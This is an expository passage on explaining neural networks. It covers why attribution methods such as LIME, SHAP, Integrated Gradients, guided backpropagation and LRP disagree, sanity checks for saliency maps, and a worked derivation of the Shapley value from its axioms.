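The researchers also asked about everyday work, where 14 participants had met disagreements between methods. Seven of them used a personal rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software, and five had no way to resolve the conflict. These 12 people are the 86% that the paper highlights. The other two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was, which is a better idea but requires users to choose a measure. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, which compares such measures on tabular data, points out that there are so many of them that users still don't know how to proceed.

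### Different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer an explanation for the disagreement. They prove that eight popular methods all do what LIME does openly, which is to fit a linear function g to the network f near the input x. In each case the scores are the weights of the function that minimises

E_ξ [loss(f, g, x, ξ)]

Here ξ is a random change to the input, and E_ξ is the average over these changes. The distribution of ξ defines the neighbourhood in which g has to fit f. The loss measures how badly g fits f, by comparing either their outputs or their slopes.

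| Method | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The immediate surroundings of the input | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus random noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | The input plus random noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | The end of the line from zero to the input | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | The whole line from zero to the input | Slopes |
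| Occlusion | The input with one feature removed | Outputs |
| LIME | The input with random sets of features removed | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | The same, with different weights | Outputs |

The two-feature network shows how much attribution scores depend on the neighbourhood used. Its slopes are (2, 1) where the sum 2x1 + x2 lies between 1 and 2.5, and zero elsewhere. At the input (1, 1) the sum is 3, so the plain gradient gives (0, 0). SmoothGrad, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each feature, moves the sum into the sloping region about 29% of the time and gives about (0.58, 0.29). Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0.5), because half of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies in that region. All three results are correct averages of the same slopes over different sets of points.

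Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well g fits in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G). This is the smallest worst-case error that any function of the same simple type could achieve over all inputs. The proof finds an input where g fits badly and builds a neighbourhood around it. For the two-feature network, every linear function is wrong by at least 0.75 at some input. The constant function 1.5 fits perfectly around (1, 1) but is wrong by 1.5 at the baseline.

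The theorem is less deep than its name suggests. It amounts to the fact that a linear explanation can't match a curved function everywhere, and the neighbourhood where it fits badly might be one that nobody cares about. Their experiment is more informative, because it uses two tests that researchers actually run. Using a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country, they changed the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the output moved. If a method ranks features well, the output should move very little. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The choice of test therefore largely determines which methods do best.

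Han and colleagues propose that users choose a method that recovers the model whenever the model is as simple as the explanation. For a linear model with continuous inputs, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass this test because they return the weights. The other five methods fail because they return each weight times the feature's value, although a small change to the loss would let Integrated Gradients and gradient times input pass.

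This is a reasonable requirement for predicting how the model responds to changes, but it doesn't suit attribution. In the rent formula, it favours the scores 10 and 50 over 200 and 150, although 10 and 50 don't add up to the difference in rent. The user also has to choose the neighbourhood for the rule.

### Error or different questions?

The rent formula also shows that two explanations can disagree completely without either being wrong. Ranking the features by contribution instead of weight puts the area ahead of the floor and reverses their order, so the rank correlation is −1. Much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured looks like this. The methods split into two groups, the gradient with SmoothGrad and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, even for logistic regression, which is linear apart from a final S-shaped curve.

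Sarpong and Commey take this view furthest, arguing that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. They say studies should instead report the choices behind each one, such as the baseline and the way of removing features. *GRANITE* (2026) accordingly defines disagreement more narrowly, comparing only explanations of the same kind. It traces their differences to how they replace absent features and how they handle interactions. Different ways of replacing absent features can cause disagreement even about a feature that enters the model linearly, if that feature depends on others in the data. The method then searches for regions of the data where the explanations agree.

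But the methods' answering different questions doesn't explain all of the disagreement. The two approximations in the study by Neely and colleagues both aim at Shapley values, yet their average τ was only 0.28, and on film-review sentences it was 0.04 for the transformer. Neely and colleagues conclude only that users can't treat the two as interchangeable, but it also seems that at least one must be a poor estimate, since they differ so much on the same quantity.

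Neely and colleagues mainly argue against using agreement between methods as a test of quality. Earlier researchers had rejected attention weights as explanations because the weights correlated weakly with other methods. By that standard, at most one of the methods tested on the transformer could be close to the ideal, with no way to tell which. Neely and colleagues reply that there may be no single ideal, because a ranking captures only a small part of what a network does and several rankings may be equally faithful. For example, if two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, it is unclear which should rank higher. In 2021 they recommended diagnostic tests instead, and in the follow-up they suggest having people check whether explanations match human intuition, which would again measure plausibility.

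Even users who settle on one method can get conflicting explanations from different models. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, studied 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions can have substantially different attributions. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type, but agreed much less between tree-based and linear models trained on the same data. These differences aren't necessarily a fault in the attribution method, because two models can match on every row of a dataset and still compute different functions elsewhere, including at the artificial inputs that many methods create by removing features. A faithful attribution should reflect that difference. An auditor therefore can't assume that an explanation of one model also holds for an equally accurate replacement.

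### Training models on which the methods agree

Another response is to change the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, train networks to minimise

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

where disagreement falls as the scores from the gradient and Integrated Gradients become more strongly correlated, and λ sets how much agreement counts. They tested this on three tables of data. With λ = 0.5 on Californian house prices, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients rose from 87% to 96% on new data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56% to 79%, although neither was part of the training. On data about electricity prices, the networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and on all three datasets they remained more accurate than logistic regression.

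Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that the gain may come from making the network more like a linear model, where most methods agree anyway. Keeping the slope constant does this, and it is the easiest way to make the slope at the input match the average slope along the line from the baseline. A bank might reasonably accept slightly worse predictions in return for explanations that depend less on the choice of method. Retraining doesn't help anyone who has to explain a network already in use, because the retrained network computes a different function.

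## Which methods fail to depend on the network?

Agreement between methods would mean little if their scores did not depend on the network. An edge detector, which outlines sharp changes in an image, turns a photograph of a bird into a line drawing of the bird without using a network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some saliency maps look strikingly similar to such drawings. They proposed two tests that don't require knowing the correct scores. In both, the researcher changes the network and checks whether the map changes too.

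### Randomising weights and labels

The weight test starts with the map for a trained network. The researchers replace the weights of the top layer, nearest the output, with random numbers and recompute the map for the same image and class. They then randomise the next layer down as well, and so on until no trained weights remain. In a variant, they randomise one layer at a time and keep the trained weights in the others. If the map hardly changes, it doesn't depend on what the network learned, so it can't help anyone debug the network.

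For the label test, the researchers shuffle the training labels, so a picture of a seven may be labelled "two". They train a second network of the same design until it gets more than 95% of these labels right, which it can do only by memorising them. It does no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compare the two networks' maps for the same test images.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, and on small networks for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They ran the label test only on the small networks. They used four measures of similarity:

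| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Signed rank correlation | The order of the pixels from the most negative score to the most positive |
| Absolute rank correlation | The order of the pixels by size of score, ignoring the sign |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | The average, contrast and pattern within small patches |
| HOG correlation | The directions of the edges in the two maps |

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. For one X-ray, taken from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a trained network and for one with completely random weights.

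Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later found that a bug in the code had kept guided backpropagation's maps identical when early layers were randomized. The claim that these maps never change is therefore too strong, and the X-ray comparison may be affected. But in Sixt, Granz and Landgraf's own runs, the maps stayed identical when only the last layer was randomized.

Whether gradient times input and Integrated Gradients pass the test depends on how the similarity between maps is measured. On Inception v3, their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the absolute rank correlation with the original maps stayed high. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Even Grad-CAM's pass depends on the measure, because by SSIM its maps for this network stayed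 about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation did.

Adebayo and colleagues argue that the bird's outline appears because both methods multiply by the input. When they multiplied a fixed image by random numbers in place of the gradient, the image still dominated the result, especially if most of its pixels were zero.

The design of a network can also produce outlines. Suppose a network slides one small filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the ReLUs around it are active. In a uniform area they are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant, and it changes only near an edge. The gradient map therefore shows edges even if the filter is random.

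### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what guided backpropagation does in a network with random weights. Take one small patch y of the image. Each filter w_i multiplies the patch by its weights and feeds a ReLU, and the network adds up the ReLUs with output weights v_i. The three backpropagation methods give the patch these scores, apart from a scaling factor:

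| Method | Scores for the patch |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Σ v_i w_i over the active filters |
| Guided backpropagation | Σ ReLU(v_i) w_i over the active filters |
| Deconvolution | Σ ReLU(v_i) w_i over all filters |

A filter is active if w_i · y is positive. Random filters point in all directions, but the active ones all point to the same side as y, so their average points along y. If y = (1, 0), for example, the active filters have a positive first number. Their second numbers are negative as often as positive and cancel out, which leaves a multiple of (1, 0). Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters with weights that are never negative, so with enough filters it reproduces the patch. The choice of class affects only the v_i and makes almost no difference.

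The gradient uses both positive and negative v_i, which cancel out and leave noise. Deconvolution also gives noise, because it includes the inactive filters, which cancel the active ones. But when a max-pooling layer discards most of the inactive filters, deconvolution also redraws the picture, though less exactly.

In experiments, guided backpropagation recovered a recognisable cat from a random network with 256 small filters, but only noise from a random network whose 4,096 hidden units each received the whole image. Filter size matters because averaging recovers a patch of about a hundred numbers far more easily than an image of 150,000 numbers.

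Training changes this result only partly. In VGG-16, a trained image classifier, the filters respond to edges and other patterns, so plain areas of the background drop out and the rest of the picture remains. Nie and colleagues compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 images and found that the maps differed much less with guided backpropagation and deconvolution than with the gradient. The researchers also made tiny changes to a photograph of a panda until the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed substantially, but the other two hardly did.

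### Why non-negative rules lose the class

Deep Taylor decomposition has a similar problem for a different reason. Sixt and colleagues traced it to the z⁺ rule, which several versions of LRP also use. At each layer, the rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix. Each column contains the fractions of one unit's relevance that go to each unit in the layer below, so no entry is negative and each column adds up to 1. Explaining the whole network means multiplying by one such matrix per layer.

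Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one third to the other. The matrix has rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). The explanation for "cat" starts at the top layer with relevance (1, 0), and the one for "dog" starts with (0, 1).

| Layers passed | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) |
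| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) |
| 3 | (0.519, 0.481) | (0.481, 0.519) |
| 5 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) |

Each layer cuts the difference between the two explanations to a third. The product of the matrices approaches a matrix whose entries are all 1/2. This matrix has rank one, so all its columns are multiples of a single vector. The relevance that comes out at the bottom is a multiple of that vector, whatever relevance enters at the top. The last layers can then change only the scale and sign of the map, and normalisation removes the scale. The relevance still adds up to 1 at every step, so a method can lose the information about which class it is explaining even if it distributes the right total.

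Sixt and colleagues proved that the columns of a product of non-negative matrices end up pointing in one direction if the sequence of matrices converges, apart from special cases such as a limit with perpendicular columns. The columns of the first matrix are the edges of a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix mixes these columns with non-negative weights, so the new columns lie inside the old cone. With further multiplications, the cone narrows to a single direction.

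Negative entries can prevent this convergence. A matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) turns every vector by 45 degrees, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) stay perpendicular however often we apply it. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance affect each other, and when the researchers removed this mixing, its maps converged as well. But negative entries are not always enough, since a common version of LRP that gives positive contributions twice the weight of negative ones still converged in their experiments.

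They ran these experiments on 200 photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another standard classifier. They replaced the relevance at the last layer with random vectors and passed two of these back through the network. They then measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified backpropagation methods. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and LRP's basic rule, which is equivalent to gradient times input in these networks. The methods that reached 0.99 also produced almost the same map for a randomly chosen class as for the correct one. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the z⁺ rule's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical.

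Some LRP users apply the basic rule to the top layers and the z⁺ rule or a similar one to the lower layers. Sixt and colleagues found that this only partly solves the problem. On VGG-16, the top layers could then make whole regions of the map stronger or weaker, but couldn't change which details stood out within a region.

### Shifting the input

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) used the opposite kind of test, a change that doesn't alter the network's outputs and so should not affect the map. One network classifies digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. A second network with the same weights receives the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and its first-layer biases compensate for the shift. If the shift adds a vector m to the input, a first-layer unit with weights w and bias b gets the new bias b − w · m. Every unit then has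 the same activation as in the first network, and the outputs and gradients are identical.

The gradient and guided backpropagation gave the same maps for both networks. Gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero did not. We can repeat the test on the two-feature network by writing u = x − 1 for each feature:

f = ReLU(2u1 + u2 + 2) − ReLU(2u1 + u2 + 0.5)

The input (1, 1) has become (0, 0), which equals the zero baseline, so Integrated Gradients gives (0, 0) instead of (1, 0.5). If we also shift the baseline to (−1, −1), the scores return to (1, 0.5).

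Kindermans and colleagues also tried a black image as the baseline, with black defined as the lowest pixel value in the data. Integrated Gradients passed with this baseline, because black moved from 0 to −1 along with the images. Then they added a chequered pattern to every image. The uniformly black baseline did not contain the pattern, so the pattern appeared in the map.

This shows that someone can manipulate a map by changing how the data is prepared, but it is weak evidence against the formula. Integrated Gradients passes for any constant shift, including a chequered one, if the user applies the same shift to the baseline. Guided backpropagation also passed, although it barely depends on the network's later layers.

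### Disputes over the randomisation tests

Researchers have challenged the weight test's similarity measures, its choice of tasks and the randomisation itself. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended Integrated Gradients, which they had helped design, against the earlier *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients scores them all zero for any network, and these shared zeros push the absolute rank correlation close to 1.

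When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. They got roughly the same correlation by multiplying an image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, so the network contributes nothing to it. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. They tested only 50 digits, but *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* later reported the same drop in the signed correlation on other networks. A heat map without signs can still mislead users.

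In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) directly tested the effect of multiplying by the input. Without the multiplication, the SSIM between Integrated Gradients maps before and after randomising the weights was almost half as high on Inception. Two approximations of Shapley values, Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP, were also sensitive to random weights without the multiplication. However, removing it means that the scores no longer add up to the change in output.

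On text, Integrated Gradients was sensitive to randomisation with or without the multiplier. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used BERT, a transformer language model, to classify film reviews. After randomisation, the typical similarity between the new and original scores was close to zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers summed the scores of these numbers to get one score per word. They suggest that positive and negative scores cancel out in the sum, which removes any trace of the input's structure. A method that fails on photographs may therefore not fail on text.

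*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the problem lies in the tasks. A digit image contains only the digit, so a good map for a trained network and a map for a random one may both highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added rectangle or circle. One network learned to identify the digit and another the added shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each, and gave a visibly different map for a random network. In another task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation again highlighted the relevant one.

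Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since both guided backpropagation and the gradient pass it on suitable tasks. Their evidence is a set of example maps, but it fits the theory. The networks they compared differed in every layer, including the early ones, which according to Nie and colleagues determine which parts of the picture guided backpropagation redraws. Yona and Greenfeld's result therefore doesn't show that guided backpropagation responds to the later layers, where it fails.

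In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom helped develop LRP, object to using the test to rank methods. SSIM depends partly on how two patches vary together, and random noise does not vary with anything. They prove that if patches never tend to vary in opposite directions, a map of uncorrelated noise gets the lowest possible expected SSIM, which is the best result on the test. A noisy method can therefore score better than a clean one even if its maps contain no more information about the network.

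They also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no top layer can make the output depend on it. The two-feature network is an extreme case, because both of its ReLUs receive the same sum, 2x1 + x2. At the input (0.5, 0.5) only the first ReLU is active, and the gradient is (2, 1). If we replace that ReLU's output weight with a random number v, the gradient becomes (2v, v), which is the same map after normalisation, apart from its sign. The gradient would therefore fail the absolute version of the weight test here, although it correctly gives the slopes of both the original and the randomised network.

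In larger networks, strong activations in the lower layers tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of units has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size. By the theorem of Binder and colleagues, random weights have only about a 3% chance of giving the weaker group the larger positive total. Residual networks such as ResNet-34 also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores of its 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores.

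In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström and colleagues (2023) propose two changes to the original test. One averages the results over samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other replaces the comparison between maps with a measure of how much more complex the explanation becomes once all the weights are random. They report that both versions are more reliable than the original, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes the same two changes. A more complex map after randomisation shows only that the method reacted to the weights, not that the original map was accurate.

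A map that stays the same when the function changes in a relevant way can't explain that function, and neither Yona and Greenfeld nor Binder and colleagues dispute this. The requirement still counts against guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule, because both theory and experiments show that later layers have little influence on the details of their maps. The case against Integrated Gradients is much weaker, since it rests largely on ignoring the signs of the attributions. A method must pass the test if the randomisation really changes what the output depends on, but passing isn't sufficient, because noise also passes.

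### Scoring methods by performance

Deletion tests, which remove the top-ranked pixels, can reverse the results of the weight test. Binder and colleagues replaced the top-ranked patches of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies, and guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The two sets of results are compatible because a method that reproduces the main object without the background may find pixels whose removal hurts the prediction, even if it would highlight the same pixels for any other class.

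Blurring keeps the altered images closer to the training images, though they still differ somewhat. ROAR, a test by Hooker and colleagues, deals with this by also removing the top-ranked pixels from the training data and training a new network from scratch, so the altered images resemble the ones it was trained on. But the new network is not the one the scores were meant to explain. If two pixels carry the same information and the original network used only one of them, the new network can use the other. Its accuracy then stays the same, which makes a correct attribution look wrong.

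ROAR also fails to distinguish methods that the theory distinguishes. Sixt and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did equally badly on it, both worse than a random ranking of the pixels.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built networks by hand in *AttributionLab* so that they would know the correct attributions. Designing only the data isn't enough, because a trained network may not use the features it was meant to use. They trained one network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edges, and it reached perfect accuracy using only the objects at the edges.

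Their main network identifies the most common of several target colours in an image. It has 17 layers and consists of simple parts, such as

ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)

For whole numbers, this function is 0 up to i and 1 above it, the same saturating shape as the two-feature network. The difference between two such steps is 1 only when x equals one particular number, so it detects that number. The network combines three of these detectors, for red, green and blue, to recognise an exact colour, then counts the matching pixels. The pixels of the winning colour therefore support the answer, the pixels of the other target colours count against it, and the background is irrelevant.

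The researchers scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well its map covered the relevant pixels and avoided the others, with 0.5 as the pass mark.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and occlusion | Pass with the true background colour as the baseline, fail with black |
| LIME | Passes or fails depending on how software divides the image into regions |
| Grad-CAM | Passes for pixels that support the answer, the only kind it can show |
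| DeepSHAP | Passes if we ignore the signs, fails if we count them |

The background was a very dark grey (20 out of 255 in each colour channel), so a barely visible error in the baseline was enough to make two methods fail.

Zhang and colleagues also used the known answers to check the performance tests. They made a second version of the network that behaves unpredictably when it receives unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. Then they ranked the attribution methods by each test and compared each ranking with the one based on the known answers. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean that the test ranks the methods correctly.

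| Test | Without unpredictable behaviour | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion: add the top-ranked pixels to a blank image | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion: remove the top-ranked pixels | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N: compare the scores of groups of pixels with the effect of removing them | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With unfamiliar inputs, the insertion test was no better than guessing. It was unreliable even without them.

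These tests give mixed results for Shapley-based methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* did not include any. KernelSHAP and exact Shapley values can't become insensitive to the later layers, as the z⁺ rule does, because they use only the network's outputs, which depend on every layer. But many users of deep networks rely on faster approximations such as DeepSHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT and passes attributions back through the layers. In the colour network, DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave neighbouring pixels of the same colour opposite signs. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar mixture of signs on a real photograph with VGG-16. In a loan decision, this kind of error would present a reason for approval as a reason for refusal.

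A method that fails on AttributionLab is unreliable on at least one network of a common type. Passing shows less, because the tests cover only designed image networks, and counting colours is much simpler than recognising a horse. The tests also avoid the hardest part of attribution, because adding or removing any relevant pixel has an equally large effect on the output, so all relevant pixels clearly deserve scores of the same size. In the two-feature network, x1 and x2 play different roles, and no test based on equal pixels can determine how to divide the last 0.5 between them.

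## What is the Shapley value, and why is it unique?

The disagreement over the last 0.5 is a small case of a problem in cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can gain by working together. *Transversality of the Shapley value* (Moretti and Patrone, 2008) describes the problem as using information about what every subset of the players can achieve to determine a payoff for each player. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953.

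### Players, coalitions and a total to divide

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a value function v. A coalition S is any subset of the players, and v(S) is the amount its members can obtain without the others. The empty coalition obtains nothing, so v(∅) = 0. The players divide v(N), the amount they obtain when all of them cooperate.

We can treat the two-feature network as a game whose players are its features. We can then define v(S) as the network's output when the features in coalition S keep their actual values and all others take their baseline values. Sarpong and Commey call this the single-reference value function. It gives v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = 1.5. If the network's baseline output were not zero, we would subtract it from every value.

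### Averaging over joining orders

Suppose that the players enter a room one at a time and each receives its marginal contribution, the amount by which its arrival raises v. This amount depends on who is already there, so Shapley's rule takes the average over all n! orders of arrival:

φ_i = (1/n!) Σ_orders [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)]

Here B is the set of players who arrive before player i in a given order. The two-feature network has only two orders:

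| Order | x1 receives | x2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x2, then x1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Average | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The Shapley value is therefore (1.25, 0.25), which splits the disputed 0.5 equally. LIME gave the same scores when it weighted all four variations of the input equally, but with three or more features the two methods usually give different scores.

Moretti and Patrone give a three-player example called the glove game. Player 1 owns a left glove, players 2 and 3 own a right glove each, and a pair is worth 1. A coalition is therefore worth 1 if it contains player 1 and at least one other player, and 0 otherwise. In each of the six orders, one player completes the first pair and receives the 1:

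| Order | Who receives the 1 |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Player 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | Player 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | Player 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | Player 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | Player 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | Player 1 |

The Shapley value is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

Many orders lead to the same marginal contribution. In the last row and in the fourth, player 1 joins the same coalition {2, 3}. We can therefore group the orders by the coalition S that player i joins, which gives the second form of the formula:

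φ_i = Σ_S [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and s is the number of players in S. The weight is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Those members can arrive in s! orders, and the n − s − 1 players who come after i can arrive in (n − s − 1)! orders.

For player 1 in the glove game, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 each for {2} and {3}, and 1/3 for {2, 3}. The marginal contributions are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so their weighted sum is again 2/3.

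*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) writes the same weight as 1/n divided by the number of coalitions of size s that player i could join. Each size from 0 to n − 1 therefore has a total weight of 1/n, split equally among the coalitions of that size. With ten players, joining the empty coalition has a weight of 1/10, while joining any one of the 126 coalitions of four has a weight of 1/1260.

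Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the value as an unbiased measure of a player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition. It is assessed before the game begins and need not match the result of actual bargaining. In the glove game, the owners of the right gloves would compete for a single partner until neither received anything. The core, which is the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by breaking away, contains only (1, 0, 0). Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, presents the core as an example of a prediction about what players will do, and the Shapley value as an example of a recommendation about what they should receive.

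### The four axioms

The story about the room does not show that anyone ought to divide a payoff this way. Shapley's argument for the rule was axiomatic. Endriss (2025) summarises this approach in lecture slides: state some fundamental properties that a good rule should have, then show that your rule has them and, preferably, that no other rule does. In the modern version of Shapley's theorem, there are four:

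- Completeness: the payoffs add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: if players i and j make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them, they receive the same payoff.
- Null player: a player whose marginal contribution is zero for every coalition receives zero.
- Additivity: if each coalition's value in one game is the sum of its values in two others, each player's payoff in that game is the sum of its payoffs in the other two.

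Unlike the first three axioms, which each apply to a single game, additivity relates the payoffs in different games. Attribution papers usually state it as linearity, which also covers weighted sums, but the proof of uniqueness needs only plain sums.

Shapley used a single axiom that combined completeness and the null player axiom. Game theorists call completeness efficiency, but Serrano warns that this name can mislead, as do Moretti and Patrone. Suppose two players can each earn 1 alone but nothing together. Dividing the joint total of 0 is then complete but inefficient, since the players would do better apart. Neural networks often produce such games, because adding a feature can lower an output as easily as raise it.

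### Why only one rule satisfies the axioms

The proof breaks a game into unanimity games, which are simple enough that nobody would dispute how to divide their value. It then divides the value of each one and adds up the results. The unanimity game u_R assigns 1 to any coalition that contains every member of R, and 0 to all others.

**Step 1: write the game as a sum of unanimity games.** We need a number λ_R for every non-empty coalition R such that

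v(S) = Σ_{R ⊆ S} λ_R

for every coalition S. We can find these numbers by starting with the smallest coalitions. A single player has λ_{i} = v({i}). For a larger coalition, λ_S is whatever remains of v(S) after we subtract the λ of every smaller coalition inside S. Each step leaves only one possible choice, so every game has exactly one such breakdown.

The number λ_S is the interaction dividend of S, the part of v(S) that no smaller coalition inside S accounts for. It is also called the Harsanyi dividend, though Moretti and Patrone use that name for λ_S divided by the number of members in S. In the two-feature network, the dividend is 1 for x1, 0 for x2, and 1.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.5 for the pair, which is the disputed amount.

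**Step 2: divide each piece.** Each piece is a game in which a coalition has value λ_R if it contains all of R, and zero otherwise. A player outside R never changes a coalition's value, so it receives zero by the null player axiom. Any two members of R are interchangeable, since both are needed for a nonzero value, so they receive equal amounts by symmetry. By completeness, these amounts add up to λ_R, so each member of R must receive λ_R divided by the number of players in R.

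The function min(x1, x2) from the first section, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), is a unanimity game for the pair. The Shapley value therefore gives each feature 1/2.

**Step 3: add up the pieces.** By additivity, a player's payoff in the whole game is the sum of its payoffs in the pieces:

φ_i = Σ_{R containing i} λ_R / |R|

The axioms determine every step, so at most one rule can satisfy all four. For the network, x1 receives 1 + 0.5/2 = 1.25 and x2 receives 0 + 0.5/2 = 0.25.

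**Step 4: Such a rule exists.** Averaging marginal contributions over all joining orders satisfies the four axioms. In any single order, the contributions add up to v(N), because each player's contribution is measured from the value reached by the players before it. A null player contributes zero in every order. If i and j are interchangeable, swapping their positions in an order swaps their contributions, so their averages over all orders are equal. When we add two games, each marginal contribution in the new game is the sum of the corresponding contributions in the old ones. Since only one rule can satisfy the axioms, averaging over orders must give the same payoffs as splitting each dividend equally.

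Dividends can be negative. In the glove game, the coalitions {1, 2} and {1, 3} each have a dividend of 1. All three players together are also worth 1, because they have only one left glove, so the dividend of {1, 2, 3} is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Player 1 receives 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each of the others receives 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. There is also a negative dividend for max(x1, x2) at (1, 1), where occlusion gave both features zero. Each feature alone has a dividend of 1 and the pair has −1, so each feature receives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

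The proof also shows how the axioms settle the dispute over the 0.5. The features x1 and x2 are not interchangeable in the full network, because x1 has twice the weight. But additivity lets us treat the 0.5 as a separate game, in which they are interchangeable because the 0.5 requires both. Anyone who wants to give x1 more of the 0.5 because of its larger weight has to reject either additivity or equal treatment of interchangeable features.

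### What happens without each axiom

Airiau, in *Cooperative Games Lecture 7*, notes that the axioms are independent, so dropping any one of them allows other rules. For the two-feature network, these include:

| Axiom dropped | A rule that satisfies the other three | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Pay each player the drop in v when it leaves (occlusion) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Symmetry | Always let x1 join first | (1, 0.5) |
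| Null player | Split the total equally | (0.75, 0.75) |
| Additivity | Divide the total in proportion to the drops when each player leaves | (1.125, 0.375) |

The last rule is undefined when the drops add up to zero, as they do for max(x1, x2). Splitting the total equally among the non-null players avoids that problem and still violates additivity.

Il Idrissi and colleagues describe two large families of rules that keep completeness. One averages over joining orders, which need not be equally likely. The other splits each dividend by fixed shares, which need not be equal. For example, if x1 receives two thirds of the pair's dividend, the payoffs are about (1.33, 0.17). The Shapley value is the member of both families that treats everyone alike, with equally likely orders in the first and equal shares in the second.

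### Which axioms are about fairness?

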